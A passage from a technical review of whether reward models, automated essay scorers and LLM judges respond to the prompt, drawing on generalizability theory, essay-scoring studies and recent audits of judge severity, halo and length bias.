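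Eight of the fourteen new pairs teach the model to prefer on-topic responses, which strengthens the match effect. The other six are ties, which discourage the model from preferring one response over another when neither belongs to the prompt. Leaving out the ties made little difference to language models trained with the resulting rewards. Their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.73 percent without the ties and 52.49 percent with them, and their MT-Bench score was slightly higher without the ties.

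Ties seem to matter more in Crome, a method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. A language model identifies qualities that should affect the score, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites responses to make them better or worse in one of these respects. The method also pairs answers with an irrelevant question and labels them as tied. For a tie, the loss is

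−½ [log σ(D) + log σ(−D)]

which is smallest when the gap D is zero. With a 9-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model, RewardBench accuracy was 79.14 percent for plain training, 83.46 percent for RRM and 85.46 percent for Crome. All the versions of Crome with tied examples did better than the version without them.

Tie labels could also make a reward model look more sensitive to the prompt than it is. Suppose a model learns to score the longer response 4 points higher when both responses fit the prompt, but to score them equally when both are off topic. With random donor prompts, V(h) is 4 × 0 / 2 = 0, so the context-blind share is zero. Yet the longer response still wins under every prompt that both responses fit, and only donor prompts close to the original would reveal this preference for length.

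Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to strengthen the connection to the prompt instead. They train a decoder to predict a numerical summary of the prompt from the response alone. The error measures how poorly the response reflects the prompt, and they add the difference in error between the winner and loser to the gap in the Bradley–Terry loss. For a 9-billion-parameter model, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.22 to 86.83 percent, compared with 85.93 percent for RRM, but safety accuracy fell from 89.73 to 88.24 percent. A good refusal may reflect a harmful request less closely than a bad answer does. They also had to switch the added term off for extreme cases.

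The decoder gave the original winning response a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7 percent of the time. But it gave the winner a lower error than the loser only 48.7 percent of the time, about what chance would give. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the error provides information that human preferences don't. It also suggests that the error is little help in judging which of two on-topic responses is better.

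Mutual information can also target a specific bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trains a reward model so that its preferences carry as much information as possible about the content of the responses and as little as possible about that bias. The developer has to name the bias in advance, whereas d includes any preference that persists across prompts.

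### Whether better scores validate the split

Accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak evidence that a reward model uses the prompt. Higher RewardBench scores therefore support a training recipe, but they don't show that its designers have correctly separated out the prompt-free part of the reward.

Prioritization, for example, may work simply because it favors pairs that the reward model finds difficult or gets wrong. Because d is a kind of average that includes the original gap, pairs with a low d will often have a small or negative original gap too. Mao and colleagues mention that other researchers already select training examples by difficulty, but they mainly compare their method with plain training and RRM. Comparing prioritization by the original gap, by the mean gap and by d, with everything else equal, would show whether the mutual-information calculation contributes anything.

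Selecting or reweighting examples doesn't always help. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of training pairs whose gap changes a lot when it alters the style of the winning response. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, updating the weights throughout training raised accuracy from 69.0 to 73.1 percent, but calculating them only once, before training, lowered it to 66.4 percent. The signal used to choose the weights clearly matters, but a useful signal doesn't have to separate the reward by prompt, since this one comes from changing the response and keeping the prompt fixed.

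A direct test of the split would need no new training. A researcher could score pairs of responses under a set of prompts, calculate d and the mean gap from half the prompts, and check which better predicts the winner under the other half. If outliers are common in real reward models, d should predict better. If they are rare, the mean gap should do about as well, and it fits directly into an analysis of variance.

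## Case studies from essay tests and automated essay scoring

Whether a score would hold under a different prompt is a fairly new question for reward models, but decades of data from essay tests seem relevant. Test designers have measured how much marks vary with the topic, and some automated scoring systems have marked essays with little or no information about the question.

### Persons, tasks and raters

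The usual study resembles Brennan's hypothetical writing test, in which each person writes essays on several tasks, several raters mark the essays, and an analyst splits the variance of the marks into components.

*Assessing the Reliability of GMAT Analytical Writing Assessment* (Siegert and Guo, 2009) did this for the GMAT, an admission test for business schools. Each examinee wrote two half-hour essays, one giving an opinion on an issue and one criticizing an argument, and each essay got two ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. The test draws its topics at random from a large pool, so few people get the same pair. Siegert and Guo found nine groups of 115 to 122 people in which everyone had the same pair. The table shows averages over the nine groups.

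| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | 0.603 | 64% |
| Tasks | 0.009 | 1% |
| Ratings within a task | 0.005 | under 1% |
| Persons × tasks | 0.147 | 16% |
| Residual | 0.171 | 18% |

(Siegert and Guo's own shares are 62, 17 and 19 percent for persons, the interaction and the residual. Their summary gives the average for persons as 0.552, which doesn't match their nine groups.)

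Ratings add very little variance and the interaction between persons and tasks adds much more, so a second essay improves reliability more than a second rating of the same essay. With these variance components, reliability would be 0.72 for one essay with two ratings and 0.79 for two essays with one rating each.

The raters may look better here than they were, because one of the two ratings always came from a machine and the groups exclude anyone whose ratings differed enough to need a third rater. But the pattern is common in performance testing. In an example from Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment*, the variance is 0.003 for raters and 0.493 for the interaction of persons and tasks. Ten tasks with one rater have a reliability of 0.82, while five tasks with three raters have a reliability of 0.73 despite requiring 50 percent more ratings.

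"Task" can mean several things in these studies. On the GMAT, the issue and argument essays have separate pools of topics, so the data can't separate the effects of topic and essay type. *Generalizability Studies* (Lane, 2001) avoided this problem with Pennsylvania's school writing test by analyzing narrative, informational and persuasive writing separately. *Modeling measurement facets and assessing generalizability in a large scale writing assessment* (Gao, Brennan and Guo, 2015) combined several analyses because no single design could separate all the facets.

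### Differences in writing and differences in judging

It is tempting to read the 16 percent as a measure of how much the raters' judgment depends on the prompt. But each person writes a new essay for each task. If y_pt is the essay that person p writes for task t, its mark is

μ + a(t) + b(y_pt) + c(t, y_pt)

The person-by-task component measures how much the last two terms vary together, after subtracting the averages for each person and each task. The context-blind term b(y_pt) changes from task to task because each person writes a different essay for each task.

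A rater who looked only at grammar could produce a person-by-task component, like the reward model that only counted words. The GMAT figures could have come from raters who never looked at the question. They also include luck, because each person wrote only one essay per task, so the effect of a bad half hour is counted as an interaction between person and task.

To separate the effects of the judging from those of the writing, raters would have to mark the same essays as answers to other questions. A testing company has little reason to pay people to do that, but researchers have done it with automated scorers.

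### Marking essays without the question

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE and TOEFL tests, developed a scoring program called e-rater. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010), in *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, compared three versions of it. All three use eight features of form, such as grammar errors, word length and the number of discourse elements (an introduction, main ideas and so on). They differ in what they know about the topic:

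- The generic version uses one formula for all topics, which the researchers fitted without any essays on the topic being marked.
- The prompt-specific version has a separate formula for each topic.
- The content version is also prompt-specific, and adds two features that compare an essay's vocabulary with that of already marked essays on the same topic.

The researchers measured agreement with a human rater by *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is

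1 − (average squared difference between the marks) / (average squared difference if the marks were unrelated)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table compares the three versions with a second human rater.

| Task | Second human | Generic | Prompt-specific | With content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE argument (139 topics) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
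| GRE issue (113 topics) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| TOEFL independent essay (26 topics) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The generic formula does not take the topic as input, so its prompt offset and context-sensitive part are exactly zero and its context-blind share is 100 percent. On two of the three tasks, it still agreed with a human rater slightly better than a second human rater did.

The exception is the GRE argument task, where examinees criticize a given argument. There the generic version fell 0.06 short of the second human, and adding the content features closed most of the gap. Those features made up 20 percent of the formula's weights on that task, compared with 6 percent on the TOEFL.

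Attali and colleagues conclude that content is not important in how people mark these essays, even though raters believe it is. In an earlier study they cite, raters gave topical analysis a weight of around 30 percent. But the same result could occur if nearly everyone wrote on topic, because relevance would then vary too little to explain much of the variation in marks, however much raters cared about it. The content features also measure only vocabulary, and a better measure of content might have explained more.

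They also defend the generic approach as valid. Human raters use the same rubric for every topic, so a single formula gives marks a consistent meaning. The generic mark for the argument essay correlated at 0.69 with the same test-taker's mark for the issue essay, compared with 0.62 for a human rater's mark. Part of that advantage probably comes from the machine's consistency, but the generic mark does appear to capture general writing skill.

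The generic version's average marks for individual topics differed from human averages by 0.05 to 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for the other versions. The lack of a prompt offset may explain the larger differences, but some of the discrepancy may come from human raters being stricter on some topics than on others, since the human marks were no more consistent across topics than the generic ones when Attali and colleagues compared both with GRE verbal scores.

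The defense works for a writing test because the topic is only a way to get people to write. It also relies on test takers cooperating, since someone who knew how the formula worked could memorize one good essay and submit it for any topic. A reward model, however, judges whether a response suits a particular request, and training will push the language model toward whatever earns a high score.

### How agreement hides neglect

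A simple calculation shows how little off-topic essays affect agreement when they are rare. Suppose a machine ignores the question but agrees with human raters on on-topic essays, with a kappa of 0.76. Both give these essays an average of 4 points, with a standard deviation of 1. People give off-topic essays 0, while the machine marks them like any others. If a fraction q of the essays is off topic, then

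kappa = 1 − [0.48(1 − q) + 17q] / (2 + 15q)

| Off-topic essays | Kappa |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.70 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.39 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.08 |

With one off-topic essay in a thousand, the machine's total failure to notice them costs 0.01.

*Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (Liu, Xu and Zhu, 2019) tested two scorers that didn't see the prompt on ASAP, a public collection of 12,976 school essays on eight prompts. One scorer was a neural network, and the other used features such as length, vocabulary size and grammar errors. Their kappas on the ordinary essays were 0.730 and 0.718. These fell to 0.169 and 0.178 after the researchers added an equal number of essays written for other prompts, each with a correct mark of zero.

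A fuller system, with a network trained to detect essays on the wrong prompt, reached 0.883 on the mixed set, compared with 0.773 on ordinary essays. The mixed set's score is higher because half of its essays have a mark of zero and are easy to score once the system recognizes that they are on the wrong prompt. The network's training examples of irrelevant essays came from the same eight prompts, so it may have learned to recognize eight topics without learning to compare an essay with a question.

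### Detecting off-topic essays

ETS had already treated relevance as a separate problem. Higgins, Burstein and Attali (2006), in *Identifying off-topic student essays without topic-specific training data*, note that e-rater had no component for judging whether an essay was off topic. Criterion, ETS's service for schools, ran a separate check. They say the most common off-topic essays were irrelevant musings by bored or hostile students. One examinee wrote a letter that began "Dear Computer!" and said she didn't have to do this part of the test.

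To detect well-written essays on the wrong topic, they used what was in effect a donor-prompt design. They tested each of 8,000 school essays on 36 topics against its own topic and against others. Their new method measured how much vocabulary an essay shared with the text of each topic, giving less weight to common words. No fixed cutoff worked, because some on-topic essays shared far more words with their topics than others did. They therefore ranked 35 topics by their similarity to the essay and accepted the essay if its assigned topic was among the top ten.

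This method wrongly flagged 6.8 percent of on-topic essays and missed 22.9 percent of off-topic ones. The miss rate is largely a result of the chosen cutoff, since a topic picked at random would be in the top ten of 35 about 29 percent of the time. The more informative result is that an essay's true topic ranked in the top ten 93 percent of the time. A method that needed sample essays on each topic wrongly flagged fewer on-topic essays (4.7 percent) but missed more off-topic ones (28.2 percent).

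A generic scorer combined with such a check would have a large match effect and no ranking interaction. This combination could explain the results for QRM-Llama3-8B, and in essay scoring a developer could build it on purpose.

Checks of this kind may also miss essays that are only partly off topic. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, inserted unrelated material, such as song lyrics or lines from Wikipedia, into ASAP essays and tested five scoring systems on them, including the one by Liu, Xu and Zhu. On average, the unrelated material raised the machines' scores even when it amounted to 25 percent of the essay's original length. Across all the alterations in the study, human raters took off about 3 to 4 points on a 10-point scale.

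The human raters had an advantage, since they knew the original essay's score when they marked the altered version. The additions also made the essays longer, which many scoring systems reward. Changing the question instead of the essay avoids this length problem.

### Language models and the wrong question

In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) evaluated a scorer based on language models by shuffling 545 answers among a test's 30 questions so that no answer stayed with its own question. The answers average 54 words and are about how to handle difficult situations at work or in a group project. Models from the GPT-5 family identify features such as suggestions for resolving a conflict, and a regression formula turns the features into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test.

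| Question paired with the answer | Average score | Answers with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 3.11 | 3.7% |
| Another on the same skill | 2.38 | 13.2% |
| One on a different skill | 1.69 | 35.0% |

Shuffling keeps the same answers and questions, so the drops of 0.73 and 1.42 points measure the average effect of matching answers to their questions and do not estimate the ranking interaction.

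The larger fall also has two causes, because the scorer uses different features for different skills, so the shuffle changed both the prompt and the rating instruction. Questions on the same skill share their features, although the formula may weight them differently, so the fall of 0.73 is a better guide to the effect of the question itself. Answers paired with the wrong question on the right skill kept about two thirds of their points above the minimum score of 1.

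Walsh and Ivan also tested whether an answer could score higher by echoing the prompt. Adding a sentence that restated the scenario made the answers 77 percent longer but raised the average score only from 3.11 to 3.12.

Other recent work tests whether a scorer can handle new topics, which is a different question. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a version of the open model Gemma 3 trained on 480 essays about two topics. The model scored 12,100 TOEFL essays on eight other topics, with each essay's own topic included in the input. Its kappa was 0.702 on a three-band proficiency scale, and its accuracy was stable across the topics.

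Stable accuracy on new topics shows that a scorer's training carries over, but a scorer can achieve it while ignoring the topic, as the generic version of e-rater did. High agreement also hid the fact that Gayed's model gave higher scores to essays by speakers of European languages than to essays by speakers of East Asian languages in the same proficiency band.

Giving relevance its own criterion may not solve the problem. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, included pertinence in a rubric for 67 Italian student essays and found that five language models were inconsistent on criteria that depend on context.

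Gayed's essays and the trained part of the model are public, so a researcher could take pairs of essays on the same topic and rescore them under the other seven topics. This would show how far scores fall when the topic is wrong and how often the model changes which essay in a pair it scores higher.

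## Case studies of language models as raters

In 2025 and 2026, several researchers analyzed language models' scores with the methods that test designers use for human markers. The raters in these studies are *generative judges*, which read a text and a rating instruction and write a grade. A scalar reward model, the kind trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, receives no rating instruction and outputs a number rather than a grade, so some findings about judges don't apply to it.

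### How strict the judges are

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) audited twelve language models from four companies, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The models scored 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam, which gives up to 200 points for each of five competencies, for a total of 0 to 1000. Every model scored each of these essays three times. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP.

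The judges' average scores ranged from 189 points below the average human mark, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 30 points above it, for Llama 3.3 70B. Correlation with the human marks, the usual measure of agreement, doesn't reflect such differences. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, although Sonnet's scores averaged 149 points lower than Maverick's. All twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56.

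On each of the four ASAP tasks, the averages of two trained human raters differed by at most 1 percent of the score range, while the judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent. Eleven judges will usually span a wider range than two raters, but even the standard deviation of severity was 8 to 15 times as large for the judges. Human raters aren't always so uniform. The severities of Eckes's 18 raters spanned 4.64 log-odds units, compared with 2.72 for the ENEM judges, although units from different tests aren't strictly comparable.

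Severity matters most when a fixed mark decides the outcome. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all the essays, meaning that their human marks were passes. Subtracting its average offset, estimated from 100 human-marked essays, reduced this to 10 percent, but the model then wrongly passed another 16 percent. A single correction may also be too simple, because severity can vary with the quality of the essay. On two of the ASAP tasks, the judges were stricter with good essays than with weak ones, and on another they were more lenient with good essays.

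The audit's analysis of variance for the ENEM essays gives these shares:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Judges | 16.7% |
| Judges × essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated runs | 7.8% |
| Topics | 3.5% |
| Judges × topics | 1.0% |

The 16.7 percent for judges comes from differences in their severity. The 56.7 percent comes from differences between essays that the judges agree on, and the 14.3 percent comes from differences they disagree on. The last two figures both combine the context-blind and context-sensitive parts, because each essay has scores only for its own topic.

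Sunkavalli describes one fixed rubric for all eight Portuguese topics. A judge given only this rubric and the essay could account for the topic only by guessing it from the essay, and its scores could still produce a table like this one.

Repeating the scoring made it more consistent but not more accurate. One or two runs per essay gave every judge a reliability of at least 0.80. Yet on three of the four ASAP tasks, even the best judge's errors were larger than the typical difference between the two human raters.

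### Halo

*Halo* is the tendency of an overall impression to influence the marks for separate qualities. Sub-scores would correlate even without halo, because good writers tend to do well on everything. Sunkavalli therefore subtracted the sub-scores predicted by a many-facet Rasch model from the actual ones and correlated the residuals across the five competencies. The average correlation was 0.26 for the judges, compared with 0.15 for human raters on two ASAP tasks.

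That comparison, which Sunkavalli had planned in advance, used different essays and rubrics for judges and humans. When the judges scored the same ASAP essays on the same qualities as the humans, the result reversed:

| | Median judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP task 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP task 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The statistic depends heavily on which raters the Rasch analysis includes. The same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analyzed them without the judges. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

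In a further test with six cheap judges, rating each competency in a separate call roughly halved the median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16.

If a judge grades relevance separately, halo could hide its neglect of the prompt, because a polished answer to the wrong question might get a good relevance grade for its style. A reward model with one output has no sub-scores to check for halo.

### When the judge or the instruction changes

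The audit also compared five pairs of older and newer models. Average ENEM scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 points from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. The other three changes were +45, −19 and −71 points.

In four of the five cases, agreement with the human marks changed along with severity. Sunkavalli had predicted that a new version could change severity without changing agreement, and that a user who monitored only agreement would miss the change. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays would detect four of the five severity shifts at least 86 percent of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays.

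These changes occurred in hosted services, where the company may alter the surrounding software as well as the model. A downloaded reward model stays the same until the developer replaces it.

In other tests, Sunkavalli kept the essays and judges fixed and changed the rating instruction. Asking for one overall mark instead of five sub-scores shifted the judges' severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations, in different directions for different judges. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order of severity (rank correlation 0.89), but rewording the English rubric changed the order more (0.56).

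Both tests change the rating instruction, not the assigned topic, so they don't show whether a judge would detect that an essay answers the wrong question.

### High agreement with disordered grades

Agreement can also hide problems with the grades. Sachdeva and Boudol studied hate speech by building one scale of hatefulness from human ratings and another from the ratings of nine language models. The two scales ordered the 5,990 comments in much the same way, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

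The positions of the ten questions on the human and model scales didn't match as closely. The questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale, which suggests that the models required stronger evidence before agreeing with them.

The answer categories of those three questions also failed to work as a scale. In a Rasch model, each step up should be harder than the last, so "strongly agree" should have a higher threshold than "agree". Suppose a question has three answers, with a threshold of 1 for the first step and −1 for the second. For a comment that makes the two outer answers equally likely, each has a probability of 42 percent and the middle answer only 16 percent. The middle answer is never the most likely, so it does little to distinguish moderate cases.

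The nine models nevertheless agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters can agree because they all skip the same categories. The problem also occurs with human raters, since the questionnaire's creators had already merged the five genocide answers into two because of how people used them.

Scalar reward models have no categories to check. But if a developer uses a judge's grades as rewards, or calculates variance components from them, disordered categories are a sign that the steps between grades may be unequal.

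### Bias terms for named conditions

Sachdeva and Boudol placed the nine models on the human scale and found that all were less severe than the median human rater, which here means they called comments hateful more readily. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

To find which questions caused the differences, the researchers added a bias term for each combination of model and question. Thirty of the 90 terms were significant. All nine models were more likely to answer yes to the overall hate-speech question than their other answers would predict, and most were less likely than expected to answer yes to the severe questions. For example, 65 percent of the human raters agreed that a comment telling an immigrant to learn the language was dehumanizing, compared with 22 percent of the models. The researchers suggest that the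 models read the severe questions more literally.

The models' thresholds for flagging a comment also depended on the group it targeted. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, but they generally had a higher threshold than expected for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had a higher threshold than expected, and the less capable models a lower one.

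These terms measure departures from the human ratings, so a model may seem too quick to flag comments about one group because the human raters were too lenient with those comments. Each comment also appears in only one version, so other differences between the comments could explain a difference between groups. The test of question order avoided this second problem because the comments stayed the same when the order changed.

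Bias terms for kinds of prompts can have the same advantage if the researcher rescores the same responses under each kind of prompt. This works for both judges and scalar reward models.

### Which summaries are hard to judge

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* tests whether people and language models have trouble with the same texts. Sixteen systems each summarized 100 news articles, producing 1,600 summaries. Eight people and 17 open language models rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

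The researchers fitted one Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings. They then calculated each summary's *residual hardness* on each dimension, which is the average distance between its actual ratings and the ratings the Rasch model predicted. If the model predicted ratings of 4, 3 and 4 from three raters, and they gave 5, 1 and 4, the distances are 1, 2 and 0, so the residual hardness is 1.

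Human and model estimates had a rank correlation of 0.371 for summary quality but only 0.089 for residual hardness. With only the three human experts and the seven largest language models included, the correlation for quality rose to 0.688, while the correlation for hardness barely changed, at 0.092. Residual hardness is an average of a few absolute residuals, which makes it a noisy measure. Noise lowers correlations, so the true gap between the two correlations is probably smaller than these numbers suggest.

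The difference between people and models varied by dimension. The next table shows how often a rating task counted as hard, meaning its residual hardness was above the median for that group of raters.

| Dimension | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Consistency means that the article supports the claims in the summary, so a rater needs the article to assess it properly. Coherence can mostly be judged from the summary alone. The models may therefore be making poor use of the article, though this doesn't establish that they are.

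High residual hardness shows only that the ratings scatter around the predictions. Some judges may check the article while others don't, or all may check it but disagree about how serious an error is. If seventeen judges ignored the article in the same way, they could agree closely, and consistency would look easy to rate.

Rescoring each summary against a different article would help distinguish these possibilities. The grades for consistency and relevance should drop sharply, while those for coherence and fluency should hardly move. In the study, the judges scored each summary only against its own article. The judges were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

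### Severity, noise and interaction

A difference in severity that looks moderate in single scores can dominate a benchmark average. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench ten times each, and the same five models judged all the answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, differences between judges made up about 22 percent of the variance in single scores. But averaging one judge's scores over 80 questions divides the variance from questions, answers and noise by 80 and leaves the variance from the choice of judge unchanged:

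0.947 / (0.947 + (1.530 + 0.266 + 1.486)/80) ≈ 96 percent

Zhu and colleagues suggest rotating the judges so that each scores an equal number of answers and their average offsets cancel. In simulated evaluations with five scores per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice 51 percent of the time with one judge, 33 percent with randomly chosen judges and 20 percent with rotation.

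Rotation cancels only average offsets. If a judge is strict on some questions and lenient on others, that interaction stays in the residual, together with random noise. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) has a similar residual. In that study, seven language models scored managers' answers in 1,946 calls with financial analysts, using thirteen measures such as sentiment and political risk. Averaged across the measures, differences between transcripts made up 34.4 percent of the variance, differences between models 33.4 percent, and the residual 32.2 percent. The transcript share varied widely between measures and was 74 percent for sentiment but 13 percent for integrity.

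Boustanifar and Mansouri's study comes closest to rescoring a response under a new prompt, because they kept the text fixed and changed what the judges had to measure. However, they again changed the rating instruction and did not ask the judges to treat a manager's answers as replies to different questions.

Repeated runs let Anand separate the two. On MT-Bench, the interaction of system, question and judge had a variance of 0.267, about six times the variance between systems.

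### Agreement from a shared bias

Anand also asked four judges to choose the better of two responses instead of grading each one. The ceiling on a single judge's reliability was then 0.986, compared with 0.600 to 0.792 for grading with the full panel. The comparison test had only 11 systems, but the lower end of its 95 percent interval was still 0.934. The comparisons were biased by response order, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

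Judges can agree this closely and still ignore the prompt, for example by all choosing the longer response. In Anand's main study, length explained 13 to 17 percent of the variance between systems on the three public benchmarks. Longer responses may have been better in some cases, so these percentages don't directly measure bias.

Kishore built a length bias into simulated scores to test whether the usual checks would detect it. Repeated runs of one judge with one rubric wording had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. Treating wordings and judges as sources of error lowered the reliability of a single score to 0.74. Averaging over four wordings and three judges raised it to 0.93, and these averages had a correlation of 0.88 with human scores.

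The length bias was the same for every judge and wording, so the analysis counted it as a real difference between the texts, and none of these figures revealed it. Kishore found it only by comparing the gap between model and human scores with the length of each text. The gap grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation increase in length. A preference that an entire panel shares regardless of the prompt would inflate reliability in the same way.

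### When the task and the text change together

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, varied the task. Thirty college students learning Chinese each wrote two stories based on pictures and two email replies. Two human raters and seven language models scored the 120 texts. With two tasks of each type and two raters, reliability was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for language models.

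The language models also differed in which email task they scored higher on average. For overall scores, the task-by-rater interaction had a variance of 0.188 for the models and 0.004 for the humans. In reward-model terms, the language models had different prompt offsets.

As on the GMAT, the interaction of student and task mixes differences in writing with differences in judging. Comparing the scores for separate qualities gives a hint about which matters more. If the interaction mainly reflected how raters use the task, it should be larger for task completion than for language use. For the human raters' scores on the email replies, it was 0.543 for task completion, 0.552 for language use and 0.608 for delivery. The sample is small, but the pattern is consistent with students writing better replies to one email than to the other.

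### The facet these studies leave out

The table lists what each study measured and which facets it crossed with that object.

| Study | Object measured | Crossed facets | What each text responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunkavalli | Essays | Judge, run, competency | Its own topic |
| Sachdeva and Boudol | Comments | Judge, question | No set prompt |
| *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* | Summaries | Judge, dimension | Its own article |
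| Song and colleagues | Students | Task, judge | Its own task |
| Kishore (simulated) | Learners' texts | Rubric wording, judge, run | One task for everyone |
| Zhu and colleagues | Language models | Question, judge | Its own question |
| Anand | Systems | Question, judge, run | Its own question |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri | Transcripts | Judge | Questions in its own call |

None of these eight studies scored the same text as a response to different prompts, so their designs leave out the facet needed to measure prompt neglect. Generative judges can be tested this way. Walsh and Ivan did so with language models by shuffling answers, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did so by using mismatched pairs.

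Several of the tools also depend on features that most scalar reward models lack. Measuring halo requires sub-scores, estimating category thresholds requires grades, and repeating runs is useful only if the scores vary. For a reward model trained on comparisons, severity is informative only when the analyst compares prompt conditions. Bias terms and variance components for interactions need none of these features, so they can be used with any model that can score a response under more than one prompt.

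Adding the missing facet would be cheap. Sunkavalli's 110,571 calls cost about $460. At that price, having eleven judges rescore each of the 977 ENEM essays three times under one donor topic would cost about $134. The judges would have to see the topic as well as the rubric in both the original and the new runs, so the original scoring might need repeating at a similar cost. If all the essays on one topic were given the same donor topic, each pair of them would show whether a judge's preference between the two changed with the topic, and the pairs together would give a context-blind share for every judge.
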